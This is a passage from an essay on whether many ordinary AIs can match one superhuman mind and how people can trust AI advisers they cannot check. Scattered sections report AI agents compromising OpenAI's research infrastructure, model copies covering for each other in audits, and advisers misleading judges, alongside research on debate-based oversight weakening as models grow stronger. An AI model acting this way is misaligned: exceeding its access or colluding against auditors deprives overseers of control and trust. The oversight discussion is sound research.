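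The crowd nearly ruined its position on the fifth move, when 35 percent voted for a move that would have given away a piece. A sound move beat it by only 700 votes. After that, the players began warning each other about moves that could lose the game. Carlsen said that he played imprecisely in the opening and that the crowd then "didn't give me a single chance".

Other crowds have lost. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014.

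These crowds clearly played far better than their average member, who would have lost quickly to any of the champions, but it is less clear that they played better than their best members. A few strong players might account for everything the crowd did well, and the other 143,000 might have made things worse by almost giving away a piece. A draw also mainly requires avoiding mistakes, which discussion and voting are good at, but a win against Carlsen might require an idea that nobody in the crowd has.

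In a fairer test, the coaches would play a series of games against Carlsen, half with the crowd and half without. The organizers would also have to stop people from consulting chess programs, since a free one would beat both sides.

### Small groups and large professions

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people are. They divided 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor accounted for over 40 percent of the variation in their scores.

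This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' intelligence. The correlation was 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

Bates and Gupta found nearly the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and the evidence didn't support a benefit from taking turns to speak. Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found that the best predictor of a group's general ability was how its members worked together,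 followed by how skilled they were.

The larger study probably deserves more weight, though it isn't independent of the first one. But both sides compared small groups with other small groups, not with a genius, so neither tested whether numbers can replace ability. At most, the research shows that two groups with equally clever members can perform very differently.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied much larger numbers of people in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages, so the estimate also includes spending on equipment. They also calculated that, across the US economy, research effort has to double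 every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

You could take this as evidence that adding researchers works, because the extra researchers did keep chips improving on schedule. It also shows how inefficient adding them can be, since each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to that rate of progress as one had in the 1970s. Perhaps people found the easy ideas first, or perhaps researchers in a crowded field duplicate each other's work. A smarter mind might avoid duplication, but if the remaining ideas need slow and expensive experiments, it might have to wait for them too.

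AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities do. If the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, the rate Google DeepMind's researchers cite, it would double more than four and a half times in a year. US research effort would take about sixty years to double that many times. This comparison holds only if an AI is as useful as a human researcher, and Amdahl's limit would still apply.

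### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are convenient subjects for this kind of experiment because researchers can run the same model alone and in a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It tested four ways of organizing the teams, including having agents work without communicating, debate as equals, or take assignments from a coordinator. On average, the teams did 0.3 percent worse than the single agents.

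The average combines very different results from different tasks. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

In planning tasks from the video game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the right place and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting. Only the crafting needed an agent, so the team used much of its effort on messages between agents.

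Kim and colleagues also explain why teams looked better in earlier experiments. When agents answer a short question in one go, a vote can cancel out their mistakes, much as Condorcet described, but in a long task one agent can build on another's mistake. The researchers found that using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already complete about 45 percent of the tasks.

Across all the tasks, better models did significantly better, while the number of agents had no clear effect. That seems to favor ability over numbers, but the experiment gave a team about as much total computing power as a single agent, like comparing four people who work two hours each with one person who works eight. People who expect a lot from Amodei's country of geniuses expect it to do more thinking in total, so this result shouldn't change their minds much. Four agents are also far fewer than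 he has in mind, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments with larger teams that built web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One reason is that each person has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from eight people to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120.

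In these experiments, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. As teams grew beyond that, both the amount per agent and the total rose. This finding covers only how much text the agents processed, so a team of fifty might still build something better than a team of eight could, and a company might be happy to pay for the extra processing.

Larger teams can do useful work. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Different agents can work on different parts of a compiler, and they can test it by running it on existing programs. The project doesn't show that one agent with the same budget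 would have failed.

### Two very long proofs

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and wrote out every step in Lean. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but the copies finished in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of code and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical help they got from a human was occasionally being told which theorem to work on.

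In the first attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers from Columbia University helped build. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group involved, explains that the platform arranges the theorems in a tree by dependency, so that people and agents can work on different branches at once. It also kept plain-language descriptions, which let the agents find and reuse each other's theorems.

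The agents were presumably about as capable after the switch as before it, so the improvement probably came from how their work was organized. Krush's tree of chess moves helped organize work in much the same way in 1999.

This project was also unusually easy to divide. An agent can assume theorem A and use it to prove theorem B while another agent is still proving A. If both theorems come from a proof that mathematicians have already accepted, A is almost certainly true, so the agents don't have to work through a long chain in order, and Amdahl's limit matters much less. The limit matters more in a search for a new proof, because A might turn out to be false and the work on B would be wasted.

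Wiles did not have this advantage. In 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in his proof, and he spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. Thirty people could hardly have divided that realization among themselves, but if each had understood the problem as well as he did, they would have had thirty chances of making it. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* rightly calls verification "the easier half".

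The classification of finite simple groups has an even longer proof. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to Scientific American, the human proof runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Many mathematicians working together had therefore already achieved something that probably no individual could have.

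In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant thought this proof was so long that getting humans to formalize it would be hopeless. They expected AI to manage it fairly soon, because the arguments need much less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem does. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalized the proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

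In both cases, people had already found the main ideas, leaving an enormous number of steps that a trained person could follow. Having many fast agents should help most with that kind of work. The agents still needed a certain level of ability. Anyone with enough money could have rented dozens of copies of the best models of 2024, but nobody formalized either theorem with them. Those agents would also have lacked a platform like Prove2Me, though, so we can't be sure that limited ability held them back.

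### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems. The company said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

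Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000, far too little to run a huge swarm of agents. OpenAI had used such a swarm the month before. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes 10,000 agents working on one problem for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time.

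OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27 percent. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent had a complete proof in Lean by October 10. In November, the Xena Project estimated that about 45 percent of the papers had such proofs. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians were asking about. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection.

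OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals are few, but they show how easily one mistake can spread when agents build on each other's work.

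Since most of the results needed only one agent, the release looks like strong evidence for ability. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for years, and some had presumably tried older models on them too. But a single agent can try many approaches in three hours, so it gets some of the benefit of repeated attempts. OpenAI also said that its standard procedure didn't produce one of the most impressive results, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis (which Claude and Alpöge proved in full the following month). Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed much more than three hours.

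To judge how much luck was involved, we also need to know how many attempts failed. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many others it had spent money on without success. In October OpenAI said the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, which means it solved or made progress on about 9 percent.

If the model had a 9 percent chance of solving each problem, thirty more attempts at each unsolved problem would solve about 95 percent of them. But if it could reliably solve 372 problems and had no chance with the rest, more attempts wouldn't solve any more. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could find out by running the model again.

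### An experiment to separate numbers from ability

OpenAI could also use these problems to test whether many weaker minds can match a stronger one. It would choose 100 problems, including some that the new model failed to solve, since a sample of only successes would overstate that model's ability. It would give them to a model from a year earlier, without internet access so that the model couldn't look up the solutions. One copy of the older model would try each problem, then ten copies, and so on up to 10,000. Mathematicians would confirm that the formal statements matched the problems, and Lean would then check the answers.

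The pattern of results would matter more than any single score. The table below shows what isolated copies of the older model would achieve if it had a tiny chance of solving every problem, or a better chance of solving half of them and no chance of solving the rest.

| Copies working on each problem | Problems solved with a 0.1 percent chance on all of them | Problems solved with a 1 percent chance on half and none on the rest |
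|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 32 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | Nearly all | 50 percent |

With up to 100 copies, the model in the last column looks more promising. Only the larger trials show that half the problems are beyond its ability. So experiments with four agents can't settle much about how four million would perform.

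The next step would be to let the copies work as a team, using a platform like Prove2Me and the same total computing power as the isolated copies. If the team solved problems that 10,000 isolated copies couldn't, organizing lesser minds would have produced something none of them was likely to produce alone. If the team also failed but one copy of the newer model succeeded, that would be good evidence that some work needs a better mind.

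If 10,000 attempts at a problem all failed, that wouldn't prove success was impossible, because we couldn't tell a chance of zero from a very small one. We could be fairly confident only that each attempt's chance of success was below about 3 in 10,000, so one of a million copies might still succeed.

In the full experiment, the 10,000 isolated copies alone would cost $100 million for 100 problems, at $100 an attempt. A smaller version with 20 problems and 1,000 copies would cost $2 million, and the older model might well be cheaper to run.

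## What hiring smarter advisers does and does not give you

Even if enough ordinary AIs can match one better mind, someone still has to decide what to ask them and whether to act on the answers. Huang and LeCun think an ordinary person can manage this, because executives and politicians already direct people who know more than they do. But some of the things an employer may want from an expert are much easier to buy than others.

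Imagine a rich woman with a leaking heart valve who can afford any surgeon in the world. She might want:

- an answer, such as "replace the valve";
- an understanding of why that is the answer;
- some way of knowing that the answer is right;
- confidence that the surgeon is acting for her benefit and not for the fee.

A rich woman can buy a surgeon's answer in an afternoon. Understanding it also takes her own time, because nobody can study cardiology for her. She may not need to understand it, since most people who take antibiotics get better without knowing how the drugs work. Even a clear explanation can be false. It is harder to find out whether the surgeon is right and honest, and her money helps less with that than she might expect.

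### Judging experts without being one

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman takes up a modern version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree on a subject where she can't rely on her own opinion. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

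The surgeons' arguments depend mostly on claims she can't check. She can still notice if one answers every objection and the other has no reply, which Goldman considers some evidence of greater expertise. But quick, smooth answers can also come from practice at debating.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't mean the researchers lied, because interests can also distort a sincere opinion.

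Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, since anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be one, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Some claims never become that easy to check. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described the problem in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). You can judge a coat before you buy it and a meal after you eat it, but you may be unable to judge a "credence good" even afterward. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased. If the woman has her valve replaced and lives another twenty years, she won't know whether she would have lived as long without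 the operation, even if she pays for ten more opinions.

Even an expert who knows the right answer may not give it. In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when the person hired to act for someone (the agent) has different goals from the person who hired them (the principal), and the principal can't observe everything the agent knows or does. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, found that real estate agents' own homes sold for almost 4 percent more than comparable homes, after about ten extra days on the market. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price earns only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, and so has a reason to advise a client to accept a decent offer now. The client could watch the agent closely and still not notice, because the advice sounds reasonable.

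### Which safeguards would survive

People rely every day on experts whose advice they can't fully check, and they mostly do well because safeguards protect them. Those safeguards may work less well with AI advisers that surpass every human, or with a staff made up of copies of one model.

One safeguard is a second opinion. Goldman shows that it adds nothing unless it is at least partly independent. Let H be the claim that the operation will help, and let X and Y mean that surgeon X and surgeon Y recommend it. The two recommendations multiply the odds of H by:

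P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X recommends the operation if it will help. Suppose each surgeon recommends it to 80 percent of the patients it would help and 20 percent of those it wouldn't. X's recommendation multiplies the odds by four, which turns a 50 percent chance into 80 percent. If Y judges the case independently and agrees, that multiplies the odds by four again, and the chance becomes 94 percent. But if Y just repeats X, the fraction for Y equals one and the chance stays at 80 percent, even if a thousand more surgeons repeat it. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers are "merely his clones", which is almost literally true of copies of an AI model.

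Copies of a model probably share motives as well as mistakes. An employer can ask one accountant to audit another because they probably aren't both thieves, but if one copy of a model would steal, another copy auditing it might well cover for it. Models from different companies would be better auditors of each other, though they have learned from many of the same texts.

Track records remain more useful for judging a superhuman adviser, because anyone can see whether it correctly predicted next month's sales or repaired a turbine. One copy's record is also evidence about all the others. After 1,000 jobs without a failure, the model's failure rate on such jobs is probably below 3 in 1,000. The record is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar jobs or temptation. An embezzler who is waiting for a large enough sum has a spotless record until it arrives. AI companies also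 replace their models every few months, so the model with the best record is often not the most capable one available.

Reputation restrains human experts because cheating can end a career. A model has no career to lose, but a scandal about one copy hurts sales of every copy, so the company that makes it has a strong reason to fix the faults that customers notice. Reputation is less effective for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. For example, patients can be delighted with a surgeon who removed their healthy appendixes if they don't know the surgery was unnecessary.

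The law has a similar gap. A court can't jail a model, but it can make the maker pay. To decide whether an adviser was negligent, courts usually ask human experts what a competent adviser would have done, and no expert could answer that if the adviser reasons beyond any human's ability. Lawmakers could instead make companies pay for any harm their AI causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. That would work when people can see the harm, as when a bridge collapses, but not when nobody recognizes it, as when a patient has an operation that no one realizes was unnecessary.

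Human limits are an important but often overlooked safeguard. A dishonest finance director has to sleep, can't be in two offices at once and must fool auditors who are about as clever. A large fraud often needs accomplices, and any of them might confess. An adviser that surpassed every human would have few of these limits. If it were one of Amodei's geniuses, it would also think much faster than the auditors, and its copies could act as accomplices.

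### The employer analogy

LeCun has a good argument that clever AI would be loyal even so. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his view that intelligence and the urge to dominate are unrelated. The smartest person in a company often isn't the boss, and may not want to be. LeCun thinks humans have this urge because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like chimpanzees and wolves. Orangutans are clever too, but he says they lack the urge because they aren't social. AI didn't evolve this way and needn't compete with people for resources, so he expects engineers to build a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

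An AI company can at least try to choose its AI's motives, put the same AI through a thousand simulated crises before deploying it, and read everything it writes at work. No employer has ever been able to do any of these with a human employee. If the company succeeded, its AI staff might be more trustworthy than any human staff, which could make the analogy even stronger.

But the comparison with employees assumes that AI will be loyal, which is what it is meant to show. Clever employees usually do what the boss asks, partly because of pay, the law, reputation and the limits on what one person can get away with. If those don't apply to an AI, employees' good behavior is weak evidence of how it would behave. LeCun's case then depends on engineers being able to build loyalty in, and saying that they will doesn't explain how.

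LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't create ambition by itself. But an adviser whose goals differ slightly from its employer's can do harm without wanting to rule anyone. The real estate agents weren't trying to dominate their clients. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down part of its training system on July 20 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An agent might do that just to finish a task. The incident suggests that companies can't yet reliably build the staff member he describes, although OpenAI did detect the problem.

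### Can weaker judges assess stronger advisers?

Researchers have tried to measure how well a judge can assess an adviser who knows more. In a method called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", which is more like hiring one adviser because a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it.

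Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read what the AI said and then chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

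Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. The consultant defended the wrong statement as often as the right one, so a judge who always believed it would have been right half the time, about as often as the actual judges were.

Debate clearly helped, but judges were right only 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss, and few people would accept those odds for a decision like heart surgery. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes. Discussion was riskier, because on panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

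Both debaters were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. So copies can be useful rivals if somebody sets them against each other, even though their agreement would be worth little. But Carro and colleagues told each copy which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both copies had a reason to mislead the judge.

An employer might also ask a weaker AI they trust to check a stronger one. The results for AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging, and its comparison is fairer because the consultant doesn't have to defend answers it knows are wrong.

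The same paper summarizes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but in every game oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. This is a bad sign for supervising an adviser smarter than any human, though nobody has been able to test this directly.

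An adviser can also mislead without lying outright. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who can question an adviser may still not know enough to ask about what the adviser left out.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

Experts can struggle to check AI even on problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their answers from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of $2.33.

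At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they looked closer and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty grading when experts rechecked the answers to other physics tests.

The physicists settled these disagreements because they could redo the calculations. A customer with no training in physics would have known only that the expert and the AI disagreed, and would probably have believed the expert. If the problems had been too hard for any human, the physicists would have been in the same position as the customer.

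The tests also suggest that a second opinion from a copy may catch some errors but miss others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried every problem twice, once with web access and once without. On one problem, only the attempt with web access used starting data from a published paper instead of the data in the question, so comparing the two attempts would have exposed the error. On another, both attempts reached the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series, so anyone who took the agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in a mistake.

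Chandra and colleagues also think that current agents lack taste in choosing problems and often focus on details that wouldn't interest a physicist. An employer who doesn't know the field may therefore get excellent work on unimportant problems.

### Proofs that need no trust

In mathematics, an employer sometimes doesn't need to trust the adviser at all. Even a deceptive model would need a valid proof to get past Lean, the proof-checking language. The employer still has to check the formal statement, but that is usually far shorter than the proof.

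This works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Programmers can similarly prove that a program meets its specification.

Most advice can't be checked by proof, because nobody can state exactly what would make it right. Suppose an AI writes the software for an insulin pump and proves that the software never requests more than ten units an hour. Nobody needs to trust the AI about that limit, but the proof can't show that ten units is safe for a particular patient. That depends on the patient's body, and biologists have no complete set of rules that a computer could use to work it out. An adviser who wanted to do harm could recommend a dangerous limit and correctly prove that the software obeys it.

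### What it costs

OpenAI's researchers have more AI expertise at their disposal than almost anyone. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the median researcher there used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026. By mid-August the median was over $600 a day, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. In November OpenAI put the median at $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

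These are customer prices, and the AI presumably costs OpenAI less. At $2,400 a day, a customer would spend $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the rapid growth. That rate can't last long, since another year of it would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

The researchers are also experts. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September post, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone who couldn't tell when to step in would probably get less for the same money.

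A single answer is much cheaper than a staff, as the $2.33 physics solutions show. Prices are also falling. Willison quotes Altman's February 2025 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year. At that rate, what costs $2,400 today would cost $2.40 in three years.

But that would buy the AI of 2026, not the best AI available by then. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models. Poorer users may therefore face a delay more than a permanent barrier. The research group Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

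How much a delay matters depends on what the advice is for. A disease doesn't get harder to diagnose because someone else has a better doctor, so last year's best model may be almost as good for a patient as this year's. But in a lawsuit, a negotiation or a stock market, people compete, so a small advantage can decide who wins. Meta's planned auction for computing power would favor the rich in those cases even if everyone had the same model.

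Cheaper advisers can also be less reliable, in ways their customers can't see. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost about 75 cents for each of the physics problems, a third as much as Astra, but solved only 27 of the 50. A customer who couldn't tell which 27 answers were right would have little use for any of the 50. Astra would be well worth the extra $1.58 a problem, which most people could afford.

Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to need more resources and worry about who will have access to them. Checking the answers costs money too. A rich patient and a poor one might soon get the same recommendation from the same model, but the rich patient could also run models from three other companies and pay a cardiologist to review their reasoning. If the reasoning were beyond any cardiologist, paying for that review would no longer help, and both patients would have to rely mostly on the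 model's record.

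## Whether the word misleads the public

A customer who can't check an AI adviser's answers may judge it partly by its name. Critics of the loose use of "superintelligence" say it misleads such people, but that accusation combines three claims:

1. People understand the word differently from the companies and officials who use it.
2. Hearing the word changes what people expect from the technology.
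3. Those expectations lead to harm.

Some of these claims can be true without the others, as with the word "light" on a bottle of olive oil. The word refers to the flavor, and the oil has as many calories as any other. A shopper who thinks it means fewer calories has misunderstood it, but if she always buys the cheapest bottle, her mistake doesn't change what she buys. If she pours twice as much on her salad because of the label, all three claims are true of her.

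Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A survey can show what people think a word means. To learn whether the word changed their expectations, researchers have to give different people different words and compare what they expect. To show harm, researchers have to look at what people go on to do.

### What the polls asked

The best-known poll on the subject is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Before asking about "Superhuman AI", it defined the term as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

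The description also included examples such as outmaneuvering human organizations and designing even better AI. According to the description, many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, critics warned of extreme risks, and supporters expected enormous benefits.

After reading this, 64 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said never made up 30 percent of the sample. About half expected superhuman AI within five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

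People gave these answers just after someone had described Bostrom's kind of machine to them, so the figures don't show what they imagine when Zuckerberg promises them "personal superintelligence". Some of the answers may also be mistakes. Asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, 23 percent called it a bad one. A few may have meant that, but the negatives in the question probably confused others.

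*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer poll by the same firm, which questioned 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. This time the firm used the word "superintelligent", but it again told respondents what it meant: AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

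The polls don't show that opposition fell from 64 to 58 percent in a year, because the first covered all adults and let them choose "not until it's safe", while the second covered registered voters and asked whether they opposed building it.

Other pollsters have used a much weaker definition. In December 2023, YouGov asked people in Britain about AI more intelligent than the average human, a standard that about half of all humans meet, and reported the answers as views on superintelligence. Of those asked, 26 percent were comfortable with the idea and 60 percent were not.

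Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* does not use the word "superintelligence". In the summer of 2025, the firm asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and 67 percent were in favor.

The machines in these four polls range from slightly cleverer than average to far beyond the best human, yet the share of people who were against or uneasy stayed between 58 and 67 percent. People may have been expressing a general worry about powerful AI and paying little attention to how intelligent the machine was supposed to be. The polls differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a guess, but a pollster could test it by giving different definitions to random parts of one sample.

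### What the polls didn't ask

A pollster could test the first claim directly by asking people what they think "superintelligence" means before telling them. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) used a suitable method to study views of AI in general. That spring, 1,087 US adults answered open questions aloud, and the firm transcribed and sorted their answers. The same method could show how many people associate "superintelligence" with a machine beyond any human, how many with a good chatbot, and how many, since the federal renaming, with any AI.

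Until someone does this, the best evidence for the first claim is indirect. Trump, Zuckerberg and Sanders use the word in incompatible ways, so a listener who always gives it the same meaning must misunderstand at least two of them. Listeners can avoid this by adjusting to the speaker, as people do with "football" when talking to Americans and Europeans, but only if they know that the speakers differ.

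Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll contains some evidence about whether ignorance of AI drives people's fears. The firm asked about 16 things AI might be able to do, and only 24 percent of people got at least 12 right. Fewer than half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans. Among those who scored highest, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped, at least until it's safe, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest.

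The people who knew most about what AI can do were the most cautious, which counts against the idea that scary words have frightened the uninformed. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge were less cautious, and 46 percent of them supported unrestricted development. Some of them do know a lot, but many also work in technology and may have other reasons to support development.

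### Experiments with names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the second claim with milder words. In their first study, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten names for a system, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". They then rated the system knowing nothing else about it.

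People who saw the system called "artificial intelligence" rated it as more capable than people who saw it called an "algorithm", "machine learning" or an "automated system". They also considered it harder for humans to control than people who saw it called a "computer program" did. The name explained 18 percent of the variation in how capable people thought the system was, which is a large effect for a change in wording.

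The effect disappeared when the questions became specific. Langer and colleagues asked how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, on a scale where 3 meant equally well. "Artificial intelligence" got about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. The largest average difference between "artificial intelligence" and any other name was only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance.

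This suggests that a grand name makes a system sound impressive without making people expect it to beat humans at any particular job. Langer and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that once people compare a system with a human, they may think of it simply as "not a human", whatever its name. The word "superintelligence" itself invites a comparison with humans, so its effect might differ from that of the names in the study.

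In a second study, 622 people read about a machine or a human manager making a workplace decision. The machine either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or rated call center staff from recordings. Overall, people trusted the machine less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". They trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" most for rating staff but least for assigning jobs, so the most trusted name depended on the task.

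Both studies predate ChatGPT. Most people now have their own experience of AI, which may matter more to them than its name.

The choice of term hasn't always affected how people answer surveys. In June 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) asked 2,000 American adults whether certain technologies needed careful management. People gave much the same answers whether the question mentioned "AI", "robots" or both (*Appendix C*).

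Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues ran a larger experiment that varied whole descriptions instead of names (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). People read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. In one version, they read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

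The human-sounding version did not substantially change people's views on jobs, safety testing or whether humans might lose control of AI. Articles that warned of catastrophe did change some views in a separate group of 97 people. The results were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles had changed people's opinion of AI's effect on society than if they hadn't. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's content than to its style. They add that small effects could still build up over years of exposure.

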